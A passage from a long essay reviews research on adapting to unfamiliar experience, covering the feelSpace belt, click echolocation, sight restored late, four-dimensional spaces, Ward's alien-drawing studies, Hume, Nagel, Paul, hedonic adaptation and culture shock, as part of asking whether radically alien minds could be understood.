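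*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) found a practical benefit that earlier studies had not. People trained with the belt for six weeks, then wore it while they explored a virtual environment and during most of the tests of what they had learned. They learned the layout better than people without belts. In the earlier studies, people had either trained with the belt but explored the virtual town without it, or worn it without training, and neither had been enough. This suggests that the belt helps people while they wear it, once they have spent some weeks learning to use it, rather than permanently improving their sense of direction.

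The belt may be slow to learn because its signal seldom reveals the wearer's mistakes. She can ignore it and still get home by reading street signs. A person using an artificial limb notices mistakes much sooner. People have learned to pick things up with a robotic extra thumb that they strap to one hand and control with their toes. Someone who holds an egg too lightly drops it, so she can improve in the same way as the woman with the cup. But learning to use the thumb is a change in movement, and a person can use it skilfully without feeling that it belongs to her body.

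### Learning to hear a room

The blind people Nagel had in mind, who click and listen for the echoes, can become extremely good at it. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had used clicks daily for more than three years. When an object was half a metre away, they could detect that it had moved three centimetres.

It was unclear whether sighted people, or people who started later in life, could learn to echolocate. *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021) reports on the training of 14 sighted and 12 blind people aged 21 to 79. Each attended twenty sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. All the blind participants were born with their conditions, though several had some sight and wore blindfolds for the tests.

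In one task, the participants stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and clicked to work out which was larger. They were right 54 per cent of the time at first, hardly better than guessing, and 79 per cent of the time by the last session. Without clicking, they did no better than guessing throughout the ten weeks, so they must have learned to use the echoes of their clicks and not some other clue in the room. In a second task, they judged which way an object was turned and improved from 38 to 69 per cent correct, where guessing would give 25.

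They also found their way through virtual mazes by ear. Over fourteen sessions, the average time fell from 119 seconds to 48, and the share of mazes they completed rose from 62 to 94 per cent. The researchers then started people facing in random directions and stopped them for 15 seconds whenever they hit a wall, and the average time rose to 110 seconds. The penalties account for about 40 of the 62 extra seconds. The rest suggests that people had partly been relying on a familiar starting position. Over the next six sessions, the average time fell again, but only to 91 seconds. People could also use their skill in mazes they had never practised.

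The learners still had room to improve compared with seven blind experts, who had each clicked daily for more than ten years. Three of the experts did the disc task and got 91 per cent right from a metre away. The sighted learners finished at 84 per cent and the blind learners at 74 per cent, from shorter distances. In the mazes, the learners did as well as the experts, and the sighted learners were faster, but the experts had only one session to get used to the equipment. *The Flexible Action System* (2019), a study of people walking around obstacles by echo, likewise found that the skill takes long experience to develop fully. It recommends that blind people combine clicking with a cane, because obstacles on the ground are easy to miss.

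Older participants improved about as much as younger ones between the first session and the last, although they were slower in the later, harder mazes. The sighted group was fifteen years younger on average than the blind group, which may explain why it did better in those mazes. But only five of the 26 participants were 60 or older, so the study provides little evidence of how well most people of 75 would learn.

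Three months later, all the blind participants said they could get around better, and 83 per cent said they felt more independent. Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that the training did not improve blind people's ability to locate ordinary sounds. The participants had learned to use one kind of information, but had not become better listeners in general.

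### Gaining sight late

In the seventeenth century, the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which just by looking if he suddenly gained his sight. Philosophers argued about this for three hundred years, partly because very few people could test it. Doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy, but in India many children go untreated for years. *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* (2013) describes an effort to find such children, operate on them and study how they learn to see.

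Five patients aged 8 to 17 took a version of Molyneux's test within two days of surgery on their first eye. Before the operation, they could tell light from dark but could not see shapes. Researchers tested them with large, simple blocks from a children's set. After feeling a block, the patients correctly picked it out from two by touch 98 per cent of the time. After seeing a block, they picked it out by sight 92 per cent of the time. But after feeling a block, they picked it out by sight only 58 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

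Three of the five children took the test again with new blocks, one after five days, another after a week and the third after almost five months. All three now did clearly better than guessing, although they had had no training, only everyday experience of looking at and handling things. So these children could not immediately match what they saw to what they had felt, but some learned to do so within a week.

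Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argued that the children may have failed at first because they could not yet see the blocks well enough to form an idea of their shapes, which left them nothing to compare with what they had felt. Their good score for matching by sight does not rule this out, because someone can match two views of the same block by noticing that both have a notch at the top left, without seeing either as a solid object. The rapid improvement would then show that the children were learning to see shapes rather than learning how sight and touch correspond. Either way, they adapted quickly, but Molyneux's question remains open.

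Other aspects of sight recover much less. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (2013), a review, reports that people who have cataracts removed after many years without sight are left with very blurred vision. A sensitive period is a stage of development when the brain needs a certain kind of experience for a function to develop fully. For example, *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* (2024) studied 14 people who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery at an average age of three and a half. Around fourteen years after the operation, sounds still weakened the first response of their visual cortex, through connections that had probably formed while they were blind.

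The most useful study for the adaptation argument tests which part of a skill depends on early experience. In *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026) tapped people on one index finger and then the other, and asked on which side they had felt the first tap. Sighted people make many more mistakes when they cross their hands. They automatically place a touch in the space they see, so they easily mix up left and right when the right hand is on the left side. People blind from birth do not make these extra mistakes.

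Nineteen people born with cataracts, who had gained their sight at ages from two months to 21 years, took part in at least one of two experiments. When they felt only taps, crossing their hands didn't affect their performance, just as if they were still blind. When the researchers mixed the taps with sounds from loudspeakers, so that people had to think about places in the room, crossing their hands harmed their performance about as much as it did for sighted people. People whose cataracts had developed during childhood behaved like sighted people in both experiments.

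Badde and colleagues conclude that people can learn to connect touch with visual space without early sight, but that early sight is necessary for doing so automatically. This is a problem for the simple account in which mistakes correct a skill and repetition then makes it automatic. Two patients in earlier studies had been able to see for years and must have watched their hands touch things many thousands of times, but they still did not make the connection unprompted, although they did better in this task without it. Adults who meet something foreign might similarly be able to deal with it when they need to, but never do so automatically.

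Late learners can do more than develop workarounds. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* (2026), a report on a scientific meeting, describes work by Pedersini and colleagues on patients who had cataract surgery between the ages of 7 and 17. These patients saw better after surgery, although many researchers used to think that the sensitive period for vision ended at about five to seven. The later pathways of their visual system changed considerably, while those nearest the eye changed little. The Frankfurt men fit the same pattern, since they had learned to ride bicycles and their brain scans showed no change in the earliest visual areas.

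### Spaces nobody has lived in

Everyone described so far was adapting to the ordinary three-dimensional world, even if they sensed it in unusual ways. A truly alien mind or world might be organised in a way that human senses are completely unprepared for. Four-dimensional spaces are the closest thing to this that researchers can offer volunteers.

People can work out a good deal about such a space from three-dimensional slices of it. The easiest way to see how is to start one dimension lower, with a flat creature that lives on the surface of a pond and can see only what is in the surface. When a cube sinks through the surface with one corner pointing straight down, the creature sees a dot that grows into a triangle. The triangle's tips get cut off until it becomes a regular hexagon, and then the sequence runs backwards and ends in a dot. If the creature counts the cube's corners as they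 pass through the surface, it gets 1, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 8.

If a four-dimensional cube, or tesseract, passed through our space in the same way, we would see a dot grow into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Its four tips would then gradually be cut off until it became an octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces and six corners. It would then turn back into a tetrahedron, facing the other way, and shrink to a dot.

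Each corner of the tesseract can be given an address of four digits, each 0 or 1, just as the corners of a square have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. Corners whose digits have the same sum arrive together. One address adds up to 0, four to 1, six to 2, four to 3 and one to 4, which makes 16 corners in total. The first four to arrive together are the tips of the tetrahedron just before they get cut off, and the six in the middle are the corners of the octahedron.

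The addresses also give the number of edges. An edge joins two corners whose addresses differ in one digit, so each corner has four edges. Sixteen corners with four edges each would make 64, but this counts every edge from both ends, so there are 32.

A patient reader can follow all this in ten minutes. She has adapted her reasoning, but her perception has probably stayed where it was.

Practice may take people somewhat further. Psychologists have put volunteers into computer-generated mazes with four dimensions, and some learned to keep track of where they had started. It is hard to tell what they had learned, because players could find their way back either by developing a feeling for a fourth direction or by remembering their position in it as a number, like the floor they parked on. Having them do sums at the same time would help distinguish the two, because a player who was keeping count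 would probably get lost. An after-effect on leaving the maze would be even better evidence of a feeling for the fourth direction.

A virtual world can also keep to three dimensions but break the familiar rules of geometry. On a flat floor, someone who walks ten paces, turns right, walks ten more, turns right again and walks another ten ends up ten paces from where she started. On a globe forty paces around, the same walk brings her back to her starting point. For example, she could walk from the North Pole to the equator, turn right, follow the equator a quarter of the way round, turn right again and walk north to the Pole. A programmer can build a game in which the floor looks flat but works like this.

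A new player would keep expecting to have one more side to walk, and would keep arriving home too early. This mistake seems no harder to learn from than reaching to the wrong side of a cup, and she might well stop making it after a few evenings, even if she could not explain the geometry. She could not learn this if the programmer changed the shape of the floor with every step she took, because she can learn from a mistake only if the world is still the same when she tries again.

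## Can people imagine the radically new before they meet it?

A player in a strange virtual world improves because she gets feedback on her mistakes. Someone who only imagines that world gets no feedback and has to rely on what she already knows. Vinge's novelists were in this position when they found they could not imagine the future past a certain point, and so is anyone who tries to picture an alien mind before meeting one.

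Someone who says "I can't imagine it" may be unable to invent a new thing, as an illustrator must when drawing an alien for a film. They may be unable to imagine an experience from the inside, such as going deaf. Or they may be unable to forecast a feeling, such as whether they would still be unhappy about their deafness five years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the first two with characters from Shakespeare: Prospero might imagine a nymph, while Ophelia might imagine seeing Hamlet. People have trouble with all three, for different reasons, yet they often cope well with things they could not imagine beforehand.

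### Animals from another planet

The psychologist Thomas Ward published the best-known experiments on invention in 1994. He asked college students to imagine a distant planet and draw an animal that lived there. Most drew creatures with matching left and right sides, limbs, and sense organs such as eyes. Ward called this structured imagination, because what people already know about a category structures the new members they invent. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, report that when he told students the creature had feathers, they also gave it a beak. Even when he told students to go beyond their wildest imagination, they kept the symmetry, the senses and the limbs.

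The pattern was strong in a later run of the task with 71 students. Of their creatures, 99 per cent had at least one familiar sense organ, 97 per cent had at least one familiar limb and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Earth's animals are more varied than that. A starfish usually has five arms around a centre, and a sponge has neither eyes nor limbs. The students presumably knew about both, but hardly any used such animals as a model.

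Ward also examined creatures from published science fiction and found the same pattern, although their inventors had presumably spent longer on them than a student spends on a drawing. The planet-wide ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* is an exception. But if professionals also tend to rearrange familiar animals, their failure to imagine a posthuman future may have more to do with how people invent things than with what that future would be like.

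In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked 105 students to invent extraterrestrials, and told some of them to make the creature wildly different from animals on Earth. These students still included the usual features of Earth animals. Ward and Sifonis concluded that new ideas generally preserve many of the central properties of old ones.

The results may exaggerate how limited people's imaginations are. The experimenters asked for an animal, and many people would hesitate to call something an animal if it could neither sense nor move. In the run with 71 students, the instructions also asked them to draw the creature so that a stranger could recognise it, which discourages anything too odd. The students may also have been right to include senses, since a creature that has to find food probably needs some way of detecting it on any planet. So a drawing with eyes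 is poor evidence that the student could not have thought of anything else, though it is better evidence of what people draw by default.

### Why the first example wins

Ward's explanation is that people take the path of least resistance. They recall a particular animal, usually one that comes to mind easily, then copy its properties and change a few of them, instead of working out from general principles what an animal might be like.

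Researchers tested this with two separate groups. Thirty students listed the first twenty animals they could think of, and 28 included the cat. The 71 students who invented creatures then said what had influenced them, and 45 mentioned at least one particular Earth animal. The animals the first group listed most often also tended to be the ones the second group used. How typical an animal seemed, or how much people liked it, did not predict its use once the researchers allowed for how readily it came to mind.

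Judges rated the originality of the drawings on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who relied on a particular animal averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 for everybody else. But the two groups were about equally likely to include sense organs, limbs and symmetry, so copying a particular animal does not fully explain those features. They probably come from the general concept of an animal, which people use even when they have no particular animal in mind.

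Humans were the one exception to the rule. Only one of the 30 students had listed humans as animals, but 12 of the 71 inventors said they had based their creature on a human, more than chose any other animal. People may think of humans and animals as opposites when listing animals, but group them together when contrasting Earth with another planet. Or they may understand all other creatures by comparison with themselves.

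People are likely to picture a more human alien if they are told that it is highly intelligent, even though intelligence alone doesn't imply features such as clothes. Marsh and his co-authors report Ward's finding that students asked to draw an intelligent creature gave it a human shape, clothes and other possessions much more often than students who were told nothing about its intelligence. In related experiments, emotional complexity and opposable thumbs had a similar effect on the creature's shape. People consider all three attributes central to being human. Arms bring humans to mind about as readily as opposable thumbs do, but they did not make people's aliens more human in the same way.

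People also tend to copy features of examples they have just seen. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave 94 students twenty minutes to invent as many creatures as they could. About half of them first spent ninety seconds looking at three sample creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail. On average, 37 per cent of the creatures these students drew had a tail and 17 per cent had antennae, compared with 15 and 5 per cent in the group that saw no samples. Both groups drew about three creatures each, so the samples did not help students produce more ideas.

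Smith and colleagues tested whether students copied the samples because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Students told to make their creatures very different from the samples still copied just as much. A separate group, who spent 23 minutes on another task after seeing the samples, also copied about as much.

People can also pick up a theme from examples. Marsh and colleagues showed students three creatures that all had fangs, spikes and weapons, and warned them not to copy anything. The students' own creatures were more likely to have horns, claws and armour, though these were not features the samples shared. On a scale where 1 would mean that every creature had horns, claws and armour, these students averaged 0.12, while students who had seen no samples averaged 0.03. Of the 142 people who saw the hostile samples over three experiments, only four both mentioned hostility and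 could name at least one of the shared features.

In the second experiment, unscrambling some mildly hostile sentences had as large an effect as seeing the monsters. This result is less certain. In 2018, many laboratories repeated an older experiment in which similar sentences had supposedly made people judge a stranger as more hostile, and they found almost no effect. The evidence for the influence of the pictures is stronger because several groups of researchers have found that people copy examples.

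Forgetting where an idea came from seems to be only part of the problem. In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) taught students made-up words that followed a hidden pattern. The words for fruit, for example, all had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. When the students had to coin their own words without copying any aspect of these, their words still tended to fit the pattern, even though they could list the features to avoid. In an earlier experiment, groups had suggested ways to improve their university, and a week later each member had to offer new suggestions. About 20 per cent of these repeated an idea from the first week. Yet when the researchers showed people the old ideas and asked who had suggested them, people rarely mistook an old idea for a new one. Marsh and colleagues conclude that people have the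 information they need to avoid copying but do not use it while inventing.

The same habit affects how people think about the laws of imaginary worlds. Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, asked Chinese students which of two spells would be harder to learn at Harry Potter's school. Of the fifty students who had to choose one, 84 per cent said it would be harder to make a bowling ball float than a basketball, and 90 per cent said it would be harder to walk through a stone wall than a wooden one. There is no obvious reason why weight should matter to magic that cancels gravity. Americans had given similar answers in an earlier study. But among other students, who could also answer that both spells were equally hard, only 46 per cent chose the bowling ball. And when one group rated the spells for heavy, complex or otherwise extreme cases and another group rated the milder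 versions, the extreme spells did not get higher ratings. People seem to bring ordinary causes into a magical world mainly when a comparison draws attention to those causes.

### Instructions that help

Asking people to be creative can make their ideas somewhat more original, but they often still start from things they know. In an experiment with imaginary fruit, 66 per cent of students who got no special instructions said they had started from a plant on Earth. Among students told to be as creative as they could, 62 per cent did so, a difference that may be due to chance. The figure was 48 per cent in a third group, who were told to let their imagination run wild and that their fruit did not have to resemble real fruit. Both kinds of instruction raised the average originality rating from 2.6 out of 7 to about 3.1, which is still low.

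When people are given a practical problem, they still tend to start from familiar things, but they adapt them to solve it. Researchers asked 135 students to invent a tool for intelligent aliens and told about half of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or other limbs. The students told this relied on Earth tools at least as often as the others, and the hammer was the most popular model overall. But only 23 per cent of them put a handle on the tool, compared with 73 per cent of the other students. Many replaced the handle with a mouthpiece or a harness that a creature without limbs could use.

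Keeping people away from particular examples in the first place helps more. According to Ward, someone who thinks of a dog will copy the dog, while someone who thinks about what any animal must do to survive has fewer details to copy. Telling people to think in such abstract terms has led to more original ideas. *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* similarly found that specific and abstract examples have opposite effects on fixation, people's tendency to get stuck on examples they have seen.

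People can also combine things that do not usually go together. Ward (2001) discusses the fantasy novelist Stephen Donaldson, who got the idea for a long series of books by combining two subjects he had been thinking about separately, unbelief and leprosy. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that a creature made from parts of several others does not derive from any single familiar thing, which is a difficulty for Ward's account. But they argue that people still build such hybrids according to five abstract schemas, which concern properties such as parts, symmetry and which way up the creature is.

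All of these methods depend on memory. *Creativity and Memory* describes a 2013 study in which patients with severe amnesia did badly on a standard set of creativity tests. Their amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events. This is what we would expect if inventing something new involves taking apart and reassembling memories.

### Hume and the missing ingredient

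David Hume tied imagination more strictly to experience. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which he began publishing in 1739, he distinguished impressions, such as the taste of a pineapple as you eat it, from ideas, the fainter copies that people think with. He held that imagination can build complex ideas freely. He could picture the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen such a city. But he claimed that every simple idea copies a simple impression the person has already had. Philosophers call this his copy principle.

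Hume gave two main reasons for thinking that every simple idea comes from an impression. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce a counterexample. He also pointed out that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so a man born blind has no idea of colour. Similarly, someone who has never tried pineapple has no idea of its taste. In his later *Enquiry*, Hume allowed that other beings may have many senses that humans cannot conceive of. On his view, humans could not imagine what such a being senses because they would lack the necessary simple ideas, however well they could combine the ones they had.

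Ward's students had a different problem. They had seen starfish, or at least pictures of them, but other animals came to mind first. Better instructions can help with this, but no instruction can supply an ingredient that a person has never had. Anyone who calls an alien unimaginable should therefore say which of the two problems she means. Vinge's novelists may mostly have had the first.

Hume described an exception to his principle. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. When he sees the others arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices that two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from his imagination, although he had never had an impression of it. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify changing a general rule.

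Hume's missing shade of blue deserves more attention than he gave it, because it shows when imagination can go beyond experience. The man who has never seen that shade has seen the ones on either side of it, so he knows in which direction the colours change and roughly how far he has to go. He would not have this help in imagining a bird's ultraviolet colours. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, and if this gives them colours that humans never see, those colours lie beyond the end of his series. He could extend the series in words, but he would have no shade on the far side to help him check whether he had imagined the right colour.

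### Bats, vampires and parents

Nagel's bat is a case of a missing ingredient. Nagel concluded that he could not imagine the bat's experience by adding to his own, taking parts away, or combining additions, subtractions and changes. He thought that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like.

Nagel argued that our inability to imagine a bat's experience does not show that the bat has none. Intelligent bats or Martians might be equally unable to conceive what it is like to be human, but they would be wrong to conclude that it is not like anything, because we know that it is. Nagel hoped that people might eventually develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing the structure of experiences to creatures that cannot have them. This might tell a person blind from birth something about what it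 is like to see. He thought that loose comparisons, such as the one between red and the sound of a trumpet, were of little use. If the project worked, it would give people representational understanding of a bat's experience, but imagining that experience from the inside might remain as hard as ever.

The philosopher L. A. Paul finds the same difficulty in ordinary life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and who has a single chance to join them. The friends say they love it, but they are vampires now, and they add that a human cannot understand what it is like. Paul thinks that deciding whether to have a first child is similar. She argues that a woman cannot know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one, and that having one may also change what she cares about. So she cannot decide rationally in the usual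 way, by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child and choosing the better one. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to find out what her life would become.

Amy Kind, a philosopher who works on imagination, replies that this underestimates what people can do with their past experiences. In her essay *What Imagination Teaches*, she argues that imagination is a skill that people can improve, and that a skilled person can use earlier experiences as scaffolding for imagining an unfamiliar one, starting from something similar and adding, removing or altering parts until they have a reasonable idea of the whole. Nagel said that roughly this procedure would not let him imagine what it is like to be a bat.

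Kind and Nagel may both be right, because how well the procedure works depends on what the person has already experienced. The missing shade of blue needs only one small step. A man who regularly eats Marmite, another yeast spread, could perhaps get close to the taste of Vegemite by imagining Marmite as a little less sweet and more bitter, so Lewis's man, who has eaten neither, is worse off than most English people. The bat's sonar is much further from ordinary human experience. Sighted people can learn to find their way by echoes, as the last section described, but they needed ten weeks of practice to gain that experience, and it would still be human hearing.

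Parenthood is somewhere in between. A woman who has gone without sleep for a week, looked after a small nephew and worried about a sick brother can combine these experiences to get a fair idea of a bad night with a baby. Paul could answer that a mother's love for her own child is a new ingredient, and that the picture is badly wrong without it. It is hard to tell who is right, because love for a child may resemble other kinds of love for some people and be quite unlike them for others. Kind's method also addresses only part of Paul's argument, since a woman who imagined a Saturday at the playground perfectly would still be judging it by her present tastes.

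Another weakness is that mistakes can add up. The man with the shades of blue can check his guess against the neighbouring shades, but someone who takes ten imaginary steps from her own life has nothing to check them against, and the ninth may rest on an error in the third. She may end up with a vivid, detailed picture that is wrong, and she won't find out unless she has the experience.

### Getting used to good and bad luck

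People can sometimes predict whether they will like something they cannot imagine. A child who has enjoyed every flavour of ice cream they have tried may be right to expect to enjoy the next one. Psychologists have studied two parts of this problem, affective forecasting and hedonic adaptation. Affective forecasting is predicting one's own future feelings. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to move back towards its earlier level after something good or bad happens.

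In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the study that made hedonic adaptation famous. They studied 22 people who had won large sums in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the comparison group at 3.8, too small a difference to rule out chance. The winners also got less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

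The paralysed accident victims in this study rated their happiness at only 3.0, clearly lower than the comparison group, though people often cite the study as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as anybody else. Brickman and his colleagues pointed out that the rating was above the middle of the scale and higher than one might expect. They interviewed everybody only once, so nobody knows how happy these people had been before. The victims rated their past as happier than the others rated theirs, but people who have suffered a great loss may well remember the past as happier whether or not it was.

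Panel studies avoid this problem by interviewing the same people every year, before and after an event. Richard Lucas and his colleagues used them to follow thousands of people in Germany and Britain, and found that adaptation depends a good deal on the event. After a wedding, the average person's extra satisfaction with life faded within about two years. After the death of a husband or wife, satisfaction took closer to eight years to return to near its earlier level. People who lost their jobs remained somewhat less satisfied even after finding new ones. Those who developed a lasting disability became markedly less satisfied and, in Lucas's 2007 analysis, recovered little over the following years.

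Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who used the British data, are more hopeful about disability. They estimated that people recover part of the loss, and more of it when the disability is moderate than when it is severe. The effects of good luck can last too. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. A 2012 meta-analysis by Maike Luhmann and colleagues, which covered more than 65,000 people, also found that the speed of adaptation varied from event to event. Overall, people adapt to many things, but not to everything.

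### Forecasting how it will feel

People tend to expect less adaptation than actually happens. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues published six studies of reactions to bad news, including the end of a romance, a lost election and failure to get a permanent university post. Young academics expected that being turned down for a post would make them much unhappier for several years. Academics who had already been turned down were not nearly as unhappy as that. Before the result of the 1994 Texas governor's election was known, supporters of Ann Richards predicted that they would be less happy a month after a defeat. She lost to George W. Bush, and a month later her supporters were about as happy as before.

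Gilbert's explanation is that people have a psychological immune system, a set of habits for making bad news easier to bear. A man who does not get a job may decide that the company was badly run. Gilbert calls the failure to account for these habits when forecasting "immune neglect." The last of the six studies tested this idea by giving students a mock job interview and then rejecting them. Some believed that one person had made the decision alone, and others that a panel had agreed on it. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss than a panel's. Ten minutes later, students rejected by one person did feel better than those rejected by a panel, but students asked to predict their feelings did not foresee this difference.

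Critics have questioned how large the error is. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that part of it comes from the way researchers ask. If they ask a voter how she will feel a month after her candidate loses, she will say how she will feel about the defeat. If they ask her a month later how happy she is in general, her answer will also depend on her job, her children and the weather. Levine's group found that forecasts were more accurate when both questions were clearly about the same feeling. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied that people overestimate their reactions even in studies that avoid this problem. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found that people who expect to feel worse than others tend to feel worse, though the relationship is modest. So forecasts contain some information, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

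In a study by Jason Riis and colleagues, healthy people failed to predict how well patients adapt to dialysis. The study compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who depended on a dialysis machine several times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, both groups recorded their mood on a small computer whenever it beeped. Their moods were about equally good, though the healthy people had predicted that life on dialysis would be much worse. The patients, in turn, overestimated how much happier they would be if they had never been ill. The patients who took part may have been coping better than those who did not, and mood is only one part of a good life. But healthy people would have been mistaken to take their own horror at the idea of dialysis as evidence that nobody could live contentedly on it.

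### What follows from a failure to imagine something

When the palaeontologist Harry Whittington showed his reconstruction of Opabinia at a meeting in 1972, the audience laughed. This sea animal lived about 500 million years ago and had five eyes and a long flexible snout with a claw at the end. Probably none of Ward's students would have drawn it. But once Whittington had good fossils, he could describe its body in ordinary anatomical terms, and biologists could argue about what it was related to. They already had the concepts they needed, but nobody had thought to combine them in that way.

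Failing to imagine something is strong evidence that it is incomprehensible only if people are fairly good at imagining things they later understand or cope with. The evidence suggests they are not. They overlook starfish when they invent animals, and they expect life on dialysis to be worse than it is. They would probably fail to imagine a truly incomprehensible alien, but they would also fail to imagine many comprehensible ones, so the failure is only weak evidence that an alien is incomprehensible. This reasoning applies to the claims about concepts, teaching and coping, but not to the claim about imagination itself, because someone who has tried hard to imagine a bat's sonar from the inside and failed does have evidence that she cannot do it.

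However, people who adapted to what they could not imagine had the advantage of direct experience or physical evidence. The dialysis patients learned what their life was like by living it, and Whittington had fossils to study. A person facing an alien mind might have plenty of evidence to study, such as messages, machines or behaviour, but she could not live as the alien to learn what its life was like.

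## How do people come to understand strangers and foreign societies?

People come to understand strangers all the time, even though nobody can live as another person. A woman who finds her new colleague cold may realise after a few months that he is shy, without having had his experiences. Successes like this make the adaptation argument attractive. Researchers have studied how people reach such understanding, in cases ranging from two people in a room to whole societies that had never heard of each other.

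### Two ways to read a mind

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued about how people work out what others think and want. According to simulation theory, we use our own minds as a model. We imagine being in the other person's situation, notice what we would feel or do, and suppose that she feels or does the same. According to the rival view, called "theory-theory", we apply general knowledge of how people behave, such as that people who have been up all night are short-tempered. Many researchers now think that people do both.

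Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two men who arrived at an airport half an hour late for their flights. One man's plane had left on time, while the other's had been delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Nearly everyone they asked thought the second man would be more upset. The respondents probably imagined standing at the gate, since few of them could have learned a rule about this.

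Each method can go wrong. Suppose an Englishwoman takes a taxi in Tehran, and when she asks for the fare, the driver tells her it is nothing. She puts herself in his place and reasons that if she refused money, she would mean it. She thanks him warmly and gets out, and he looks appalled. An Iranian friend then explains taarof, a code of politeness that includes making offers the other person should turn down. She can now correct her mistake by imagining that she had grown up refusing fares out of courtesy, in which case she would expect the passenger to insist on paying.

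She might instead have learned the rule that Iranians who refuse payment want you to insist. The rule works in taxis and shops, but when her friend's aunt gives her a scarf, she insists on paying for it and the aunt is hurt. She can add an exception for gifts, but there will always be a case that her rules do not cover. In such cases it helps to go back to the other method and ask herself, for example, why a woman who had spent two weeks knitting a scarf would want money for it.

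In both cases, she realized her mistake from the look on someone's face, and she needed her friend to explain the first one. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in which people who tried to take someone else's perspective judged that person's feelings and preferences no more accurately than people who did not try. People did better when they could ask the person. William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then had each of them watch the film and guess what the other had been thinking at particular moments. Strangers usually scored about 20 out of 100, and close friends only about 30.

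### Living abroad

People who move abroad have to make sense of everyone around them at once. The usual account is that they start out delighted, become miserable and then recover. In 1955 the sociologist Sverre Lysgaard reported on 200 fellow Norwegians who had held grants in the United States. Those who had stayed between six and eighteen months seemed less well adjusted than those who had stayed for shorter or longer periods. He concluded that adjustment follows a U-shaped curve, though he had compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

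Five years later, the anthropologist Kalervo Oberg described culture shock almost as an illness, with symptoms such as excessive hand-washing and fits of anger. He thought everyone who moved abroad went through the same stages: a honeymoon, a crisis in which they were hostile to the country, a gradual recovery and finally acceptance.

When researchers began to follow the same people for months, most of those people did not fit the U-curve. In *The U-Curve on Trial*, Colleen Ward and colleagues (1998) gave questionnaires to 35 Japanese students within 24 hours of their arrival in New Zealand, and again after four, six and twelve months. The students were most depressed and had the most difficulty with everyday social life on the first day, and both problems eased after that, without the initial honeymoon the curve predicts. But the long flight may have worsened their first answers, and because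 they weren't surveyed before they left, we don't know how they had felt at home.

The same study measured depression separately from social difficulty. On arrival, students who found social life difficult were no more depressed than the others (a correlation of −0.05). After a year, those who found it difficult tended to be somewhat more depressed (0.36). So someone can learn how to behave in a country and still be unhappy there, as the driver in Leeds was.

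The largest test followed 2,480 teenagers, with an average age of 17, who left 46 countries to spend most of a year with host families in 51. Demes and Geeraert (2015), in *The Highs and Lows of a Cultural Transition*, asked them about stress twice before they travelled and four times while they were away, starting about two weeks after they arrived. They subtracted each student's stress before departure from the later scores, then used a statistical method to group students whose stress changed in similar ways. They found five patterns among the 2,015 students who answered at least one survey abroad.

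| Pattern | Stress abroad, compared with before departure | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse J-curve | Rose sharply on arrival, then fell | 64 (3.2%) |
| Inverse U-curve | Rose gradually, then fell in the later months | 98 (4.9%) |
| Mild stress | Slightly higher throughout | 819 (40.6%) |
| Minor relief | Slightly lower throughout | 951 (47.2%) |
| Resilience | Much lower throughout | 83 (4.1%) |

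Only about one student in twenty followed Oberg's curve, and just over half were less stressed abroad than before they left, perhaps partly because the months before a long journey are stressful. The number of groups is also debatable. A model with six groups fitted the data slightly better, but Demes and Geeraert rejected it because one group was very small and hard to interpret. They also surveyed 578 friends who had stayed at home and found only three patterns among those they could analyse, which suggests that going abroad makes people's stress change in more varied ways.

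Most of these students adapted, in the sense that they coped. Only 111 of the 2,480 went home early, although 29 per cent changed host family at least once. It is less clear how well they came to understand their hosts. The nearest measure was how easy or difficult they found it to adapt to things such as local manners and what people think is funny. A student may find Turkish jokes easy to adapt to because she has learned when to laugh, even if she doesn't understand why they are funny.

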